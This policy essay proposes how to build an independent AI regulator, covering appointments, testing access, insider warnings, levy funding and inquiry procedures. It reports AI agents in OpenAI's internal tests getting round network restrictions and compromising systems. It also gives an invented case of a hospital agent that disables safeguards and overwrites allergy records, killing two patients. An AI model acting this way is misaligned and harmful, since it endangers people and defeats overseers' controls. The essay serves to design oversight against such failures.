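The regulator could have five commissioners with fixed terms, whom the government could remove only for misconduct or incapacity. If commissioners serve for five years and one term ends each year, a president elected for four years can replace four of the five. With ten-year terms, one ends every two years, and the same president can replace only two. But AI changes a lot in ten years, so long-serving commissioners would depend on newer staff for technical knowledge.

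Mexico's experience showed that a two-thirds vote is not enough of a safeguard, so each appointment should also need support from at least one party outside the government. To avoid long vacancies like Kenya's, the law should keep departing commissioners in office until their successors arrive.

### Access and independent testing

The regulator needs a legal right to examine any frontier model a company has, released or not. Kalkar and colleagues propose a way to settle the disputes this would cause. Before testing, evaluators would write a plan listing the evidence they need. A company that objected would have to offer an alternative, and if the two sides couldn't agree, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If information were still missing, the evaluators could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

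That last outcome protects the public only if the company cannot release the model in the meantime. The testing period should begin only when the testers have what they asked for. Otherwise, if they have 30 days, a company could use up most of them arguing about access.

The regulator should also run tests of its own, on its own computers, with questions the company has not seen. It cannot repeat everything, but random checks go a long way. Suppose a tenth of a developer's reported results are false and the regulator reruns 20 chosen at random. The chance that these include at least one false result is

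1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The false result is harder to recognise because an AI model can give different answers to the same question. The Japanese regulator's failure at Hamaoka and the drug regulators' success with patient records both support independent checks of this kind.

### Warnings from insiders

Employees, contractors and visiting evaluators should be able to report a danger to the regulator without telling the company first. A report through a channel like this exposed the Hamaoka falsification, but the London Capital & Finance and Stanford cases showed that receiving a warning is not enough. The law should require the regulator to log every report, pass it to someone who did not clear the model, and reply within a fixed time. Protection against retaliation should cover pay, promotion and company shares, because the American ban on "blatant" interference left Boeing free to punish people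 through their salaries.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes requiring companies to record each important decision about a frontier model before acting on it. The record would name the person responsible and include any objections. The supervisor would read the full record and the public would get a summary, but the objectors' names would be disclosed only to the supervisor. The paper compares this protection to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished.

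### A separate investigator

A body other than the regulator should investigate serious incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for American aviation. The investigator would need its own budget and the power to preserve and seize computer logs, but no power to approve models. The regulator should have to respond publicly to the investigator's recommendations within a set period.

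Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside investigator could ask why that took two months, and whether other developers have missed similar signs.

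### Moves to and from companies

Mehta recommends a waiting period before officials can join AI companies. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI developers, keeping people with recent industry jobs off governing boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Kalkar and colleagues favour rules under which evaluators would stand aside if they or their close family held shares in the company.

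Strict limits would also shrink an already small pool of recruits. A reasonable compromise is to bar officials for a year from joining any company whose models they assessed. With so few frontier developers, this could exclude officials from most of the industry, so the regulator should pay them for that year. The bar should also cover temporary staff loans, which Japan's rules allow.

These rules won't stop regulators and developers from thinking alike. Many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed considered targeted remedies for this cultural capture largely unworkable. They also described government ethics offices as less rigorous about AI than about older industries, because the offices know too little about the jobs involved. Training those offices would be cheap but would probably have a modest effect.

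### A public record with tiers of secrecy

Nguyen and colleagues recommend defining three tiers of disclosure before there are any secret findings, because governments tend to classify more and more information if nobody sets limits. The table adapts their tiers and adds a requirement from Kalkar and colleagues that every evaluation produce a public statement.

| Tier | Contents | Who can see them |
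|---|---|---|
| Public | The fact that a test took place, its overall result and limits, the regulator's decision and reasons | Everyone |
| Confidential | Full findings, including trade secrets | The company, the regulator and any inquiry |
| Classified | Details that could help someone cause serious harm | People with security clearance |

If a model gave useful help with making a dangerous virus, the public would learn that it had failed a biological test and that the regulator had blocked its release. The instructions it gave would stay secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues add a sensible rule that the supervisor may keep a record's contents secret but never its existence. They would also require the supervisor to state a reason and a time limit whenever it withholds something.

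### Three ways to pay

| Source of money | Who chooses the evaluators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company under assessment | The company | Evaluators who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient |
| A pooled levy | A separate administrator | Companies may bargain over the rate, and politicians may cut it |
| Taxation | The government | Legislators can starve oversight without openly abolishing it |

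The best evidence on these choices comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants that could pollute heavily had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Plants could often buy an audit for less than the measurements cost, which suggests that auditors were inventing some of the figures. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system on a random half of 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

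Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to do this. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants in the new system also reduced their pollution.

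The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show whether the central fund would have worked without the repeat visits. An AI evaluation is also harder to check than a pollution reading, which another engineer can repeat with the same equipment. A government that wants similar results should copy all four parts, including the random checks.

### Combining a levy with taxes

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar compulsory fund. A separate administrator would collect the money, choose the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they concluded. A company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators could not earn more by finding more faults, nor could they sell the company advice on fixing them.

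The closest precedent for funding AI oversight is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which checks the work of American auditors. Listed companies have to pay for it, and the SEC approves its budget. Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what users may post, through an irrevocable trust. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it initially put in, but the board depends on the company to add more when the trust runs low.

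Kalkar and colleagues also cite the fees that drug companies pay the FDA. The AI Now Institute regards them as a warning, because the agency negotiates with the industry over how they are used. The two views are compatible. Compulsory fees are useful, but the companies should have no say in the regulator's targets.

Nguyen and colleagues want to separate three jobs that a single body might otherwise do. Money for writing standards would come only from outside the industry, companies would help to pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations. Each company would sign one agreement to provide money for several years and access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. The plan is less specific about who would pay the evaluators. Taxes could pay for standards, and a pooled levy could pay for testing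 tools and evaluations.

Funding an oversight body through taxation alone would be risky. Ball points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American limits on exports of AI chips. Both parties have often supported its work, but Congress has not given it enough money to do it properly.

### A worked example of the levy

The figures in this example are invented. Five developers have a combined revenue of $100 billion a year, and oversight costs $220 million. Taxes provide $20 million for standards, and a levy of 0.2 per cent of the developers' revenue raises the other $200 million.

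| Developer | Revenue | Levy | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $80 million | 40% |
| B | $30 billion | $60 million | 30% |
| C | $20 billion | $40 million | 20% |
| D | $8 billion | $16 million | 8% |
| E | $2 billion | $4 million | 2% |

Kalkar and colleagues divide their fund into five accounts. Here the administrator might spend $120 million on evaluations, $25 million on better methods and training, $5 million on public reports and $20 million on administration. The remaining $30 million would go into a protected account for retests and incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

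Developer A supplies $80 million a year, 40 per cent of the money. If it paid evaluators directly, it could threaten to take that money elsewhere. Under the levy, it owes the same amount whoever the evaluators are and whatever they find. It could still go bankrupt or delay its payments in court, so the fund also needs savings. Charging 0.3 per cent in the first two years would raise an extra $200 million, enough to replace A's payments for two and a half years.

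The levy should fall due automatically so that a hostile director could not decline the money, as the acting director of the American consumer bureau did. A levy based on revenue would undercharge a young company like E if it had little income but a dangerous model. The administrator could charge more for complex evaluations, but companies would then have a reason to resist extra tests.

### A recovery procedure agreed in advance

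After a failure, ministers usually decide whether to hold an inquiry, who will run it and what it may examine, even if they share the blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare rules set in advance to those of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by a set amount, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. The law that creates an AI regulator could include similar rules for the regulator's own failures. The time limits below are illustrative.

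- **Trigger:** an inquiry starts if a model that the regulator cleared contributes to a death, if a company obtained clearance with false evidence, or if the regulator ignored a credible warning of serious harm. The incident investigator decides whether one of these has happened.
- **Appointment:** the head of the national audit office chooses the panel from a list that the legislature approved with cross-party support. People on the list already have security clearance.
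- **Scope:** the panel can compel evidence and must examine the regulator's part in the failure itself, unlike the committees that reviewed the stockbrokers' regulator and the FDA.
- **Deadline:** the panel publishes the basic facts within 30 days and a full report within six months. The government can remove dangerous details but cannot delay the rest.
- **Interim powers:** the regulator can suspend or restrict a model for 14 days, and needs a court's approval to continue.
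- **Follow-up:** an independent reviewer reports every six months until two reports in a row find that the reforms are working.

The deadline has two stages because, in the British BSE crisis, the full inquiry reported only after the new food agency had opened. The follow-up is open-ended because the outside reviews in the stockbrokers' case ended while there were still problems.

An inquiry should judge officials on what they knew when they cleared a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask whether the officials disclosed the evidence, stated their uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. If officials expected punishment for every bad outcome, they might refuse to clear any model, much as a surgeon can keep his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients.

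Mehta recommends exercises based on realistic incidents, which would measure how quickly people sort reports and act on them. Mehta also notes that recovery rules are useful only after failures that leave something to repair, a limit no procedure can remove. A central bank can lend money in a financial crisis, but nobody has an equivalent tool for a misaligned AI system that has already spread.

### An invented failure

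In this invented case, the regulator clears an AI agent that manages hospital records. Four months later, the agent bypasses a safeguard to finish a backlog and overwrites thousands of patients' allergy records. Two patients die after receiving drugs they were allergic to.

On day 1, the developer reports the deaths and the regulator suspends the agent's use in hospitals but not elsewhere. The regulator publicly acknowledges that it cleared the agent. The investigator orders both organisations to preserve their logs and announces that the deaths have triggered an inquiry. The officials who cleared the agent take no part in reassessing it.

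By month 1, a court has extended the suspension and the panel has published the basic facts. The agent had passed every test, but the regulator's own tests lasted less than an hour, and it relied on the developer's logs for longer tasks. One of the developer's engineers had warned through the insider channel two months before the deaths that the agent sometimes switched off safeguards, but nobody at the regulator had read the message. The regulator rechecks nine other agents that it cleared in the same way and restricts two of them.

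At month 6, the panel publishes its full report. The panel finds that relying on the logs was defensible, because the regulator was short of computers and its officials had recorded the risk. It finds no excuse for the unread warning. The public version omits how the agent defeated the safeguard. The regulator accepts nine of the panel's ten recommendations and explains why it rejected the other.

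At year 2, the reviewer finds in its third report that seven of the nine accepted reforms are in place. The reviewer also gave the regulator's staff 20 test models with hidden faults, and they found 14 of the faults, compared with six in the first review. The regulator has since refused one release despite pressure from a minister. Public trust fell from 58 per cent before the deaths to 37 per cent, and has since risen to 46 per cent. Performance and independence have improved, but trust is still below its old level and durability is unknown, so the reviews continue.

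### The basis for each provision

| Provision | Main support |
|---|---|
| Single safety aim | Several cases |
| Cross-party appointments and rules for vacancies | Two cases, Mexico and Kenya |
| Random checks by the regulator | Several cases and the Gujarat experiment |
| Pooled funding | The Gujarat experiment, as part of a package, and the failure of the Office of Thrift Supervision |
| Insider channel | One clear success, at Hamaoka |
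| Separate investigator | One case, American transport |
| Rules for recovery | Some case evidence for the deadline, scope and follow-up; none for the whole procedure |
| Limits on staff moves | Mostly argument |
| Access to unreleased models | Argument alone |
| Tiers of secrecy | Argument alone |

### Speed and expertise

Leading companies release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a developer might release three more during a six-month inquiry. The inquiry would still be useful because it examines the regulator's methods, which change more slowly than the models. Interim powers can deal with the immediate danger. For routine oversight, Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model.

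Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that each developer publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check it. If building keeps getting faster and checking does not, the only complete answer is to hold back releases until the checks are finished. That would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones.

Ball opposes a central government regulator because he expects it to adopt new technology slowly and to attract lobbying from AI companies and from professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers. He proposes that the government license several competing private bodies instead. Developers that joined one voluntarily would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If a body proved negligent, the government could revoke its licence, and all the developers that had joined it would lose that protection.

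The threat of losing protection should discourage developers from choosing a lax body. But the government might hesitate to carry out the threat, because doing so would punish careful companies along with careless ones. American lenders' freedom to choose their regulator is also a worrying precedent. Having an administrator assign evaluators, as in the pooled fund, is a more direct way to keep developers from choosing a lax one.

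The shortage of experts would affect private bodies too. Ball concedes that the British and American government institutes had, by most accounts, recruited capable staff by 2025. Better pay would help keep them, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships for students who agree to work in evaluation afterwards.

### Voters and security agencies

Independent commissioners would make decisions that voters could not reverse at the next election. Elected legislators should therefore decide how much risk is acceptable, and the regulator should apply that standard and explain its decisions. Mehta suggests sunset clauses, under which the regulator's powers expire unless the legislature renews them. These would give voters a regular say, but opponents could abolish the regulator by doing nothing, and companies could demand concessions at each renewal. It would be less risky to require a legislative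 debate every five years and keep the law in force unless legislators repeal it.

Security agencies could capture the regulator even if companies did not. The regulator would need secret information about threats, and its findings would interest intelligence agencies and the military. Nguyen and colleagues warn that it could become a branch of the intelligence services. They would let a small group of officials with security clearances share information that improves the tests, but would not let them write the tests. Mehta would bar the government from using companies' reports for other purposes and would keep the models out of those reports. Testers could still examine a model fully on the company's premises without taking a copy. The older cases offer little guidance because food inspectors and securities regulators rarely discover anything a government could use as a weapon.

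### The weak protection of American agencies

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the United States has no good substitute for leaders protected from dismissal. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a five-member commission, but Sunstein doubts that Congress can make it independent. He suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause, though nobody could enforce the promise. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) favors independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. Private bodies would be harder for a president to direct, but FINRA's court cases suggest that they would need close government supervision to be lawful, and the president could dismiss the supervisors.

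Congress can still pass rules that apply no matter who leads the agency, such as an automatic levy, fixed publication dates and a right for companies to appeal. State regulators would provide a second check if Congress did not override state laws. A president could still press the commissioners to clear a favoured company's model, but they would have to publish the test result and their reasons for ignoring it.
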